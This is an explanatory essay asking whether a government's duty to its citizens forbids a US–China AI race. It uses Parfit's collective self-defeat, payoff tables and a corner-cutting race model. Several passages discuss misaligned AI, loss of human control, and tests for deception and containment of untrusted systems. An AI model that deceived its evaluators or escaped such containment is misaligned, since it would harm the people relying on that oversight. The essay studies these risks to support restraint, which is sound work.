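# Can a government's duty to its own citizens forbid an AI race?

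## What is the argument, and which duty does it appeal to?

An AI race is a competition between states, nearly always the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. Supporters usually argue that a rival with better AI could threaten their country's security and prosperity, so their government has a duty to its people to get there first. Several philosophers and policy researchers have replied that racing exposes the racing country itself to great dangers, including war and AI that nobody can control. If they are right, the same duty may forbid a government to race.

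The United States government has explicitly argued for racing. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) carries the heading "Winning the Race" and opens with a statement by President Donald Trump, who calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. According to the plan's official web page, winning will bring flourishing, competitiveness and national security "for the American people".

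Trump returned to the theme in September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. According to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Mike Johnson, the Republican House Speaker, accepted the need for some guardrails but warned that losing the edge to China would threaten national security. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, wanted to slow the pace of development "in order to protect the American people". Johnson and Jeffries both appeal to the safety of Americans but disagree about which policy protects it.

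### What racing assumes

Racing here means directing national AI policy mainly toward reaching AGI or superintelligence before a rival, and giving up some safety to do so. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches capable humans at almost all mental work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Ordinary technological competition does not count as racing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out that a country can pursue a general technological lead without any project to build superintelligence first.

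The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find four assumptions behind the case for racing:

- AGI is technically feasible soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while competitors lack it gains a decisive advantage, meaning a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who holds that advantage.
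- Some rival is already racing, or probably will.

The argument depends partly on how soon AGI is expected. If it were a century away, a country would have little reason to sacrifice safety for it now. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that many experts now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it has already arrived.

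People who believe in a decisive advantage expect AGI to automate most labour, large groups of AI systems working together to speed up economic and technological progress, and superiority in those fields to lead to military superiority. Trump seems to hold some version of this belief. Innocent (2026), in *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*, reports him as saying that the winner will gain a decisive global advantage. Katzke and Futerman think two further conditions must hold. The leap in military capability must be very fast, because other states could match a gradual improvement or interfere with it. It must also undermine nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still answer an attack with nuclear weapons remains hard to dominate.

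The usual fear is that an authoritarian state will gain the advantage, make its rule permanent and abolish free elections abroad as well as at home. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that any opposing state with such a lead would be a grave threat. The assumption about the rival makes the argument urgent, but it may be the weakest of the four. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

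A critic of racing need not dispute these assumptions. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. They argue that a technology able to overwhelm a great power's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if its makers lost control of it.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a powerful AI system. Engineers can repair a misaligned system while they are still able to switch it off, but not after they have lost control of it.

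### Why a government owes protection to its own citizens

Most people think that a government should look after its own citizens first. Philosophers call this partiality, which means giving more weight to some people's interests than to others'. A partial duty like this is a special obligation, which is owed to particular people because of a relationship with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* contrasts it with natural duties, which everyone owes to everyone. For example, anyone at a bar who sees someone slip poison into a stranger's drink has a natural duty to warn her. But if a man has promised to remind a friend that she has given up alcohol for Lent, only he has to remind her.

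Citizenship is an awkward case because most compatriots (citizens of the same country) never meet. The Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy (2023) describes their relationship as relatively impersonal and sorts the defences of special duties between them into three groups: instrumental, institutional and relational. The first two derive the duties from general duties of justice, while the third derives them from the relationship itself.

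On Ronald Dworkin's relational account, people can have obligations to fellow members of a community that they never chose to join. The members must see these obligations as special to the group, owed by each member to every other, and arising from a wider concern for one another's well-being. They must also suppose that the group's practices show equal concern for all. Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing a relationship for its own sake involves treating it as a source of reasons to act, so people with good reason to value a relationship have good reason to think that they owe something to the others in it.

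The Stanford entry tests such views with the example of a neighbourhood reading group that counts every local resident as a member. The group is worthwhile, but a resident who stays at home hardly wrongs anyone. Outsiders can also object that they shouldn't receive less merely because they are outside the relationship, even when their need is greater. Scheffler calls this the distributive objection.

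Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, avoids much of this by treating duties to compatriots as a way of carrying out the general duties everyone has to everyone else. Some tasks go better when particular agents are responsible for them. If hundreds of bathers all swam out to rescue one drowning person, they would get in each other's way, and more people might drown. Appointing a lifeguard avoids this by making the general duty of rescue one person's special responsibility. Goodin argues that national boundaries similarly make each state responsible for particular people. General considerations can override this assignment in exceptional cases, and all states together are responsible for a person whom no state protects.

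These accounts disagree about how deep the duty goes, but they have less room to disagree that protection is at its core. Goodin lists protection against attack among the things that a state owes its citizens, even when they are abroad. Dworkin requires a community to show equal concern for its members, which it could hardly claim to do while neglecting their survival. *The Justification of Associative Duties*, an essay on what people owe to family, friends, comrades and compatriots, describes a common belief that they should protect one another against "bad luck and bad people". In the case of AI, a hostile government with a decisive advantage is an example of bad people, while an accident or a misaligned system is closer to bad luck. A duty of protection that covered only the hostile government would be oddly narrow. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument in law,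 that the human right to life gives states a positive obligation to prevent AI from becoming a threat to life.

One of Goodin's own examples seems to weaken the argument. A state may let its factories emit fumes that harm its own citizens, although international law forbids it to send the same fumes across a border. Perhaps, then, a government may gamble more freely with its own people's safety than with anyone else's. But Goodin explains such permissions by saying that a state may demand occasional sacrifices from its citizens "so that all may prosper", and a race that left the citizens as a whole less safe would not fit that explanation. It is also unclear whether citizens have agreed to the gamble. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe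 and controllable.

### The argument in steps

With the duty in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. A government has a special obligation to protect its citizens from grave harm.
2. Racing raises the risk of certain catastrophes, including loss of control, serious AI accidents and war between great powers.
3. These catastrophes would strike the racing country's own citizens as well as foreigners.
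4. The protection that racing gives those citizens, chiefly against a rival's decisive advantage, does not outweigh the added danger.
5. Restraint, which means holding AI development to a pace or within limits that safety allows, is open to the government, alone or through cooperation with its rival, and would protect the citizens better.
6. Therefore the government's obligation to its citizens requires restraint or cooperation, and forbids racing.

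The conclusion follows only if the duty concerns how safe the citizens actually are, given what the government can reasonably know. A government that meant well but chose the more dangerous policy would have failed in this duty, like a lifeguard whose rescue method makes drowning more likely. Derek Parfit's work on aims that people achieve less well by pursuing them makes this idea more precise. A modest increase in the chance of a very large harm may be enough to support the argument, which does not require that a race will end in disaster.

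No premise mentions what a government owes to foreigners, so a reader who gives their interests no weight can accept every step. The argument therefore answers a common suspicion that restraint is a favour to the other side. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States could show that it is holding back, considers the objection that restraint is an undue concession and replies that the motive is to benefit the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue from national self-interest. They note that a moral case for racing, on a cosmopolitan view that counts everyone's interests, would also need to claim that one country's victory would be much better for the world.

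Still, a state's interests can differ from those of its citizens. Roussel and colleagues take a state's self-interest to consist mainly of survival, prosperity and position in the international system. For an argument about protecting citizens, position matters only to the extent that it makes them safer. Katzke and Futerman describe a case where it might not. Even a fully controlled superintelligence could give the few people who command it enough power at home to end liberal democracy. Citizens would then have lost their say in how the state treats them, even though it had won the race.

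But because the argument leaves foreigners out, it offers no objection to a race whose dangers would fall only abroad. Goodin and others who think governments owe something to outsiders have additional reasons to object to such a race, but those reasons need a separate argument.

### Where the main replies strike

Few defenders of racing reject the duty itself (premise 1), but some would widen it. The *Action Plan* promises growth and discovery along with security, and a government might say that it owes its people these benefits too, and soon. That is a fair point, but it mostly adds a reason for racing to the comparison in premise 4. Defenders would still have to show that getting the benefits earlier is worth the extra danger, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think cooperation could deliver most of the benefits anyway.

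Trump has denied that racing is especially dangerous (premise 2), complaining that critics of fast development bring up "things that won't happen". A subtler way to deny the premise is to grant that AI development is dangerous but argue that moving fast now would make it safer later, because a country far ahead could slow down at the dangerous stage, while a country in a close contest could not. AsiaOne reported that Trump made a loose version of this claim too, saying that winning would help to address the risks. A more technical version is that research on preventing misalignment may need advanced systems to study, so slowing AI development could also slow the safety work.

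Premise 3, that citizens share the danger, is hardest to deny when the danger is loss of control, which Roussel and colleagues treat as a public cost that threatens both the developer and the rival. With accidents and war, a government might hope that distance or good defences would protect its own people.

Amodei and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner have both argued that a rival's lead would be worse. This is an objection to the weighing of protection against danger in premise 4. Someone can accept the duty and all the risks and still think that life under a dominant authoritarian power would be the greater harm.

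Other critics deny that any useful restraint is available (premise 5), because they expect the rival to carry on regardless. Roussel and colleagues quote a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing might be warranted if the other side were certain to race. But they find that certainty implausible, and add that a government's own conduct influences whether its rival races.

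## In what sense can loyalty to one's own people defeat itself?

A government that races to protect its people could endanger them in two ways. Racing might create more danger than it removes, whatever the rival does, in which case the government can help its people by stopping on its own. Or racing might give its people some protection whatever the rival does, but leave both peoples less safe when both governments race than if neither did. In that case, stopping alone would expose its people to more danger.

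### Parfit's definitions

The British philosopher Derek Parfit explored this difference in two 1979 papers, *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* and *Prudence, morality, and the prisoner's dilemma*, and at greater length in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Under his early definition, which Sachs (2004) quotes in *Is Objective Consequentialism Self-Defeating?*, a moral theory is self-defeating if its believers think they ought to do things that will make them achieve their moral aims less well.

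The book starts with the aims that a theory of how to act gives people. Under the self-interest theory, each person's aim is that his own life go as well as possible. Under what Parfit calls common-sense morality, people have special obligations to their children, friends, clients and fellow citizens, among others, so a parent's aims include her own children's safety. Parfit then asks whether people achieve these aims less well because they follow the theory.

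Self-defeat is indirect when it comes from trying to follow a theory, or from having the character of someone who always follows it. Sometimes the person misjudges. A man who steals whenever he thinks he will get away with it may end up in trouble so often that honesty would have served him better. Parfit doesn't count this against the self-interest theory, because the fault is the man's. Parfit is more interested in people who never misjudge and still suffer for their character. In one of his examples, a man's car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He promises the only other driver a large reward on arrival for taking him home. But he is a hopeless liar who never acts against his own interests, so the driver can tell that he won't pay and leaves him there. He would have done better as someone who keeps promises even when that is against his interests.

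A theory is directly self-defeating when doing exactly what it requires defeats its own aims. Parfit argues that the self-interest theory can never be directly self-defeating for one person, because someone who always does what is in fact best for himself cannot make his own life worse by doing so. The same reasoning applies to a duty to protect compatriots, since the policy that protects them best cannot protect them less than another policy would.

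A theory is directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if everyone successfully follows it, each person will achieve the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had. The simplest cases arise when the theory gives people different aims, each person's success depends partly on what the others do, and no one's choice influences anyone else's. Parfit calls theories that give people different aims agent-relative. Loyalty to one's own people is agent-relative because it requires the American government to protect Americans and the Chinese government to protect the Chinese.

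The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma. The police question two partners in crime separately. If both stay silent, each gets two years in prison, and if both confess, each gets ten. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets twelve. Whatever his partner does, each man saves himself two years by confessing, so two self-interested men will confess and serve ten years instead of two. Parfit points out that limited unselfishness would not help them. If their lawyers chose for them, each putting his own client first, the clients would still serve ten years.

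### Two parents

In Parfit's main moral example, two parents cannot communicate. Each can save her own child from some harm or save the other's child from a somewhat greater harm.

| | The other parent saves her own child | The other parent saves yours |
|---|---|---|
| You save your own child | Both children suffer the greater harm | Yours suffers neither harm, hers suffers both |
| You save her child | Yours suffers both harms, hers suffers neither | Both children suffer the lesser harm |

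Whatever the other parent does, your child suffers less if you save him yourself. The same is true for her and her child. But if you each save your own child, both children suffer the greater harm, when they could both have suffered the lesser one. Neither parent has made a mistake or been selfish, since each has done the best thing they could for their own child.

The example assumes that a parent's aim is for her child to be safe, whoever saves him. Parfit thinks this is the right aim when protecting a child from harm, since a parent would be wrong to insist on attempting a rescue that someone else was more likely to complete. He allows that some benefits may be different, because children should receive them from their own parents. Even then, the problem can arise if each parent could either help her own child a little or enable the other parent to help that parent's child somewhat more.

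Parfit doubts that two parents will often face this choice, but he thinks larger groups face it constantly. Poor fishermen who share a declining stock are one example. Each can feed his own children slightly better by fishing without limit, whatever the others do. But all the children eat much worse if nobody limits his catch than if everybody does.

### Two governments

Parfit extends the idea to states. He thinks that in some cases, if every government puts its own citizens first, all their citizens will be worse off than if none did. An invented example shows how this could happen in an AI race.

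Suppose two governments must each decide whether to accelerate AI development or hold it back. Each government that accelerates lowers its own people's risk of being dominated by the rival by *g* percentage points and raises the other people's risk of domination by the same amount. It also adds *h* points to the risk of a catastrophe that would strike both peoples, such as loss of control. The table shows the change in total risk to one government's own people, compared with both governments holding back.

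| Own government | Rival | In general | *g* = 3, *h* = 2 | *g* = 3, *h* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accelerates | Holds back | *h* − *g* | −1 | +1 |
| Holds back | Accelerates | *g* + *h* | +5 | +7 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 2*h* | +4 | +8 |

If *g* = 3 and *h* = 2, accelerating makes the government's own people 1 point safer when the rival holds back. It also makes them 1 point safer when the rival accelerates, because their risk rises by 4 points instead of 5. So a government that cares only about its own people will accelerate either way, and so will its rival. But when both accelerate, their gains against each other cancel, while both additions to the risk of catastrophe remain. Each people ends up 4 points less safe than if both governments had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, with governments in place of the lawyers.

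With *h* = 4, accelerating makes the government's own people 1 point less safe whether or not the rival accelerates. So the government has a reason to stop even without a treaty or any trust in its rival.

Comparing the rows shows that accelerating changes the risk to a government's own people by *h* − *g*, whatever the rival does. If *h* is greater than *g*, accelerating is individually self-defeating, which means that a government that accelerates to protect its people puts them at greater risk, whatever the rival does. If *h* is above zero but below *g*, accelerating is only collectively self-defeating. Each government protects its own people by accelerating, but when both do it, the risk to each people rises by 2*h*. If *h* is zero, a race leaves both peoples as safe as they were before.

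The example treats a point of domination risk as being as bad as a point of catastrophe risk, and the results depend heavily on that. Someone might think catastrophe is twice as bad, perhaps because it could kill everyone, while people can survive under foreign rule. On that view, accelerating is individually self-defeating when *g* = 3 and *h* = 2, because twice 2 is more than 3. Someone who thought domination was twice as bad would reach the same verdict, with the same *g*, only if *h* were above 6. The example also assumes that the two governments are alike and the risks add up. Researchers have published fuller payoff tables for AI races, but this example is enough to distinguish the two kinds of self-defeat.

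When *h* is greater than *g*, a government that accelerates has misjudged what would protect its citizens, much as Parfit's thief misjudges what is good for him. The duty to protect compatriots has not really defeated itself. Parfit thought such mistakes were not worth discussing as objections to a theory. But a mistake is the more useful finding for citizens, because anyone can criticise the government for it without revising a moral principle.

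Parfit doubted that pairs of states often face a true prisoner's dilemma. His example was the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, which many writers had described as one. If both sides can develop new weapons secretly, each has to decide on research before it knows what the other has chosen, and they may then face a true dilemma. But each can see the weapons that the other produces and deploys, and both make such decisions repeatedly. What one side does now may influence what the other does later, so building more weapons may not be better for either of them. Parfit also thought it unclear that progress in research alone would let one country dictate to the other. These doubts apply to AI to the extent that each government can observe the other's progress and respond to it.

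### Parfit's revisions of common-sense morality

Parfit thinks that common-sense morality should change where it is directly collectively self-defeating. He proposes three additions:

- R1: In such cases, everyone should ideally do whatever will enable each person to achieve his moral aims better.
- R2: Where a shared benefit depends on voluntary contributions, each person should contribute if he believes that at least *k* people will do so.
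- R3: Each person should give no priority to the people to whom he has special ties, if he believes that enough others will act in the same way.

Cooperation benefits those who take part only if at least *k* people cooperate. Among fishermen, for example, *k* is the smallest number who can make their own children better off by limiting their catches together than if nobody limited his catch. Even when more than *k* fishermen cooperate, each could feed his own children slightly better by cheating. Parfit therefore thinks that a father needs a moral principle, as well as love for his children, to make him cooperate.

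With two governments and *h* = 2, both have to hold back for their people to be safer than in a full race. If one holds back alone, its people face 5 points of added risk, compared with 4 in a full race. With more countries, it might be enough for a smaller share of them to hold back. Suppose there are five, and each one that accelerates spreads its 3 points of domination risk evenly over the other four. If all five accelerate, each country's people face 10 points of added risk. If one country holds back alone, its people face 11. But if two hold back, their people face 8.25 points each, even while the other three race.

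R3 would lead the two governments to hold back because they would count both peoples equally. Accelerating makes a government's own people 1 point safer and the other people 5 points less safe, so nobody would choose it from an impartial standpoint. Each people is also safer when both governments reason this way.

The revisions require much less of a government whose rival will not cooperate. R1 describes what everyone should ideally do, and Parfit says it no longer applies when some people will not comply. R3 applies in that case, but only if enough others will cooperate. If a government has good reason to think its rival will accelerate regardless, the ordinary priority for compatriots applies again, and with *g* = 3 and *h* = 2 that priority favours accelerating.

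Parfit accepts that parents may be unable to follow his revisions in extreme cases. He imagines two strangers, each with four children in mortal danger. Each can save either one of his own children or three of the other's. If both save their own, two children survive instead of six. Parents who love their children may find it impossible to do anything else, and Parfit thinks it better on the whole that they go on loving them. But he thinks governments ought to be able to stop putting their own citizens first when this would be better for all their citizens.

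People who can communicate may not need the revisions. Under common-sense morality as it stands, each parent should then promise to save the other's child if the other promises the same. That is the best thing she can do for her own child, because the other parent will save him only if she makes this promise. Two governments that can negotiate are in a similar position. With *g* = 3 and *h* = 2, a joint promise to hold back would leave each people 4 points safer than a full race, so each government's duty to its own people is a reason to seek such a promise.

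Either government could still make its people 1 point safer by breaking the promise while the other kept it, so the problem of the man in the desert returns. If each government knows that the other will break its word for even a slight benefit to its own people, neither will rely on the promise. A government may therefore protect its people better by being known to keep agreements, including some that it would gain by breaking.

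### Does self-defeat show that a principle is wrong?

Parfit believes that collective self-defeat damages a moral theory but not the self-interest theory. The self-interest theory concerns what is rational for one person, so it need not turn out well when everyone follows it. He argues that morality, however, is a collective code for how we should all act. For example, a follower of Kant asks what he could rationally want everyone to do. No parent could rationally want all parents to put their own children first when this would be worse for every child, including his own.

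A defender of racing might reply that a government's duty is more like a professional's. In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, Robert Adams (1989) compares the self-interest theorist to an investment adviser or a sports coach, who doesn't promise that the advice will still work if competitors follow it too. A government could say that it serves its people on the same terms. But it would then give up the claim that every government in its position ought to race, and it could hardly complain on moral grounds when its rival raced.

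Adams also questions whether morality has to be a collective code in Parfit's sense. He sees no reason to reject a moral theory because everyone's perfect obedience to it would have somewhat worse results than perfect obedience to another theory, since people will never obey either perfectly. He thinks it makes more sense to ask what would happen if a society publicly taught the theory and people followed it as imperfectly as they usually do. This is a good objection to judging a morality for all humanity by an impossible standard. It is weaker when applied to two governments, because an agreement between two parties is at least possible.

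His other main objection is that Parfit treats moral duties as if they were all about results. A doctor may believe that she should do her best for the patient in front of her, even if this uses up money for equipment that would help later patients more. Because she is committed to acting this way, she won't think her morality has failed if it produces worse results overall. Some of a government's duties may be like this. Citizens may want their government to be loyal to them, and not only to reduce their overall risk. But the duty to protect them from death is mostly about what happens to them. Parfit makes a similar reply about children, whose suffering matters even if their parents have done nothing wrong. He writes that morality is not "a set of pointless rules, intended merely to test our obedience".

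Adams also draws on the philosopher Arthur Kuflik, who argued that common-sense morality already contains what Parfit wants to add to it. The fishermen can see from ordinary morality alone that they should try to limit their catches together, and that it would be unfair for one of them to fish freely while enough others hold back. According to Adams, Parfit granted this in his *Comments* (1986), a reply to critics. The concession weakens Parfit's claim to have refuted common-sense morality, but it helps the case against racing, which then needs no unusual moral theory. Adams writes that when everyone gains more from cooperation than from competition, "none can reasonably feel betrayed by their special protectors".

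Gruzalski (1986), in *Parfit's unified theory of morality*, objects that the charge of self-defeat does not apply to common-sense morality where its duties concern rights, comparative goods or following rules. A comparative good is something a person has only in relation to others, such as first place in a race. If every parent helps her child to come first, the parents may waste a lot of effort, but they could not all have done better by that standard if none had tried. National power is partly comparative too. In the two-government example, the *g* points are comparative because what one people gains the other loses, and they cancel when both sides accelerate. The collective loss comes entirely from *h*. A government that cared only about its position relative to its rival would therefore lose nothing in a race that left the two level. Its citizens would still be 4 points less safe, so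 the objection works only for a government that puts national standing ahead of their safety.

Appealing to rights is a less reliable way to avoid self-defeat. Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, discusses a case that Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau devised. Charlie and Debbie each have an urge that will make them kill three children. Each has a drug that would reduce their own killings by one or the other's by two. If each aims above all not to kill, each should take their own drug, and each will then kill two children. If they give each other the drugs instead, each will kill only one. So a rule against killing can defeat itself in the same way as a parent's concern for her child, at least if its followers aim to kill as few people as possible. Adams would probably deny that the rule gives them that aim.

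Budolfson (2024) makes a more radical objection in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, a paper in Campbell and Torpman's collection *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change*. He argues that sound moral principles can be collectively self-defeating, so self-defeat cannot show that a principle is wrong. In a stampede, everyone would be better off if everyone stopped. But anyone who stops alone will be severely injured and help nobody, so each person should keep running.

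In another of Budolfson's cases, 1,000 people sit in isolation booths and choose between options A and B. If all choose A, each gains 99 units of good, and if all choose B, each gains 100. If they split, those who chose A gain 10 and those who chose B lose 100,000. Budolfson thinks each person should choose A, since the others will see the same danger and choose A too. This holds even though everyone knows they would all be better off if they all chose B. He concludes that asking "what if everyone did that?" cannot settle what one person should do. If people ought to cut their pollution, the reason must be something else, such as the harm it does.

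He also answers Adams's point about acts and results. The people in the stampede together cause harm, and they would cause none if they all stopped. So even a morality concerned only with what people do can require each of them to take part in something worse than the alternative.

Budolfson's cases seem to show that collective self-defeat alone cannot oblige one person to act as if everyone else were cooperating. They are less damaging to the idea that people should try to escape such situations together, because his people are in booths or a panicking crowd, where they cannot make agreements. If the people in the booths could talk, they would have good reason to agree on B, and nobody would gain by switching to A afterwards. Two governments can talk, and although they may be more tempted to cheat, each has only the other to convince.

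Hammerton considers a moral theory that might avoid this self-defeat. It holds that each person should bring about the outcome that ranks best from his own standpoint, and Hammerton builds Parfit's solution into the ranking. An outcome in which everyone cooperates then ranks above any in which someone doesn't, even one where a person cheats and his own child does best. If the two governments ranked outcomes this way, their prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained.

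Hammerton answers the complaint that such a change is ad hoc by saying that Parfit had an independent reason for it, which is that people often go wrong by considering only the effects of each act and ignoring what a set of acts does together. But even on Hammerton's version, a parent ought to save the other parent's child only if that parent will save hers.

### A government acting alone

Collective self-defeat therefore cannot show that a government must hold back against a rival that is certain to race. Chappell (2021) illustrates this in *Parfit's Ethics* with a case from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A human and an alien that cares only about paperclips each choose whether to cooperate. Whatever the alien does, a billion more lives are lost and two more paperclips are saved if the human cooperates. Yet more lives and more paperclips are saved if both cooperate than if both refuse.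 Chappell thinks it is benevolent for the human to refuse if the alien's choice is independent, and he suggests that cooperation may be valuable only for what it achieves.

Foreigners matter morally, but their safety has no weight in a duty that concerns only compatriots. If *h* is below *g* and the rival will race regardless, a government that holds back makes its own people less safe and does nothing else that counts towards the duty.

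The calculation changes if the government's restraint makes the rival more likely to hold back. By holding back, the government gives up *g* − *h* points of safety for its people. If the rival holds back as a result, the government's people gain *g* + *h* points. So restraint protects them better if it raises the chance of the rival's restraint by more than (*g* − *h*)/(*g* + *h*). With *g* = 3, the increase must exceed 20 percentage points if *h* = 2, and 50 if *h* = 1.

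The required influence shrinks as the danger of catastrophe grows, and falls to zero once *h* reaches *g*. While *h* is below *g*, the duty to compatriots is a reason to negotiate, make conditional offers and find out how the rival would respond. It becomes a reason to stop alone only if the rival is likely enough to follow, or if racing adds more danger at home than it removes.

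## Does racing make loss of control and serious accidents more likely?

In the example of the two governments, the case against accelerating depended on *h*, the risk of catastrophe that each government adds when it speeds up. So critics of racing need good reason to think that a race makes loss of control and serious accidents more likely, and some idea of how much.

A government that races by definition gives up some safety for speed, but this does not necessarily make loss of control or serious accidents more likely, because the government might give up only precautions that were doing little good. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume that racing increases danger, as many earlier writers have argued, and then describe several ways it could cause harm.

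### How speed could outrun safety work

The argument uses a simple model from Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. Every AI developer has a capability frontier, which is the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far. It also has a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The developer avoids disaster as long as the frontier stays inside the range.

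Safety progress extends the range. Risk evaluation lets the developer locate the frontier and the edge of the range. Capability restraint is the ability to hold the frontier back until the range has grown. Carlsmith compares the task to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime give off poison gas when touched. The explorers need a heat lamp to melt the slime and a torch to see it, but they must also be able to stand still until the slime has melted.

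A race shortens the time available for safety research at each level of capability. Suppose that AI advances one level a year, and that safety researchers need nine months with the systems at one level to make the next level safe. They have three months to spare. If a race doubles the pace, each level lasts six months and they fall three months short. After four levels they are a year's work behind. This assumes that safety research goes no faster. If the race also doubled the speed of safety research, the researchers would need four and a half months and would again finish in time.

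Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that safety research would keep up, because competition gives developers a reason to move people and AI systems onto raising capabilities and fending off rivals. Nobody knows how much labour the hardest safety problems require, so a racing country is betting that they need relatively little. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence, but disbanded the team in 2024, and reporters found that it had not kept the promise. This is consistent with their argument, although it doesn't show that competition was the reason.

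Racing also encourages secrecy. A developer that fears imitation will share less of its research, which makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes and for the public to hold the developer to account. Legislators and other institutions already need time to respond to a new technology, and secrecy makes it harder for them to respond well.

Finally, a race makes it harder for developers to stop. Much safety research consists of tests for dangerous abilities, deception or hidden aims. A test that reveals a danger protects people only if the developer then holds the system back, and a developer worried about falling behind may not. Some other safety methods, such as ways of containing a system that its developers do not trust, work only up to a certain level of capability, so they too depend on developers being able to stop there. This seems the most serious of the four problems, because faster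 safety research would not keep a developer from going ahead despite the results.

Accidents with less powerful AI could happen for similar reasons. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) quotes a warning by the researchers Geist and Lohn that the riskiest time comes just after AI makes something new possible, before its users have learned how it fails. Competition tempts states to use a technology during that period. During the Second World War, when the American military moved rapidly from biplanes to jets, more than 15,000 people died in aviation accidents on American soil. The amount of wartime flying must account for some of those deaths, but the case shows that a country hurrying to arm itself can do great harm at home.

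### A model of teams that cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rivalry could create a high risk of disaster when teams must choose between safety and speed. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

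| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI works safely | 1 |
| Another team wins and its AI works safely | 1 − *e* |
| The winner causes a disaster | 0 |

The letter *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When *µ* is large, the teams usually differ so much in skill that dropping a few precautions rarely changes who wins.

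In the first case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, so all the teams face the same choice and settle on the same safety level. We can find that level by considering what happens if one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*.

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than another team's winning, so it gains *εse*/*µ*.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now less likely to work safely. This costs it *ε*/*n*.

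The teams cut corners until the gain from cutting more equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If this value is 1 or more, they take full precautions.

With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the race has an even chance of ending in disaster. Each team wins half the time and succeeds in half of those cases, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would expect 0.5. But if only one did, the other could raise its own expected payoff to about 0.54 by cutting its safety level to about 0.82, and the careful team's would drop to 0.33. A team would not gain by dropping out either. The remaining team would have no reason to reduce safety, so there would be no disaster, but its success would be worth nothing to the team that left. The race is therefore collectively self-defeating in the sense explained earlier.

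This model represents partiality through enmity, *e*. A government would have an *e* of 0, and would take every precaution, if it gave everyone's interests equal weight and expected the rival's AI to do as much good as its own. It would have an *e* of 1 if it cared only about its compatriots and expected them to get nothing from the rival's success. Enmity therefore depends on what the government expects from the rival's AI as well as on its partiality. Even a wholly partial government would have little reason for enmity if a foreign AI brought its people cures and cheaper goods and left them free. An impartial government might have strong reason for enmity if it thought the rival's victory would be terrible for the world.

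The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster when *µ* = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Halving the enmity between two ignorant teams removes the danger completely. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are racing.

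The race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak sees that it needs to take risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to cut corners on safety to stay ahead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* later qualified this result. In its model, learning about a rival can also make the race less dangerous, because states that discover they are far apart compete less.

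Secrecy can reduce the risk by keeping rivals from reacting to each other's progress, but it also increases the risk by shutting out people who might have noticed a dangerous mistake. Armstrong and colleagues model only the first effect, although they mention that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

Nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for real AI developers, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that precautions slow a team down. If careful companies attracted better staff or more customers, some precautions might make up for the delay they cause, and teams would have less reason to drop them.

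### Can safety research make a race safe?

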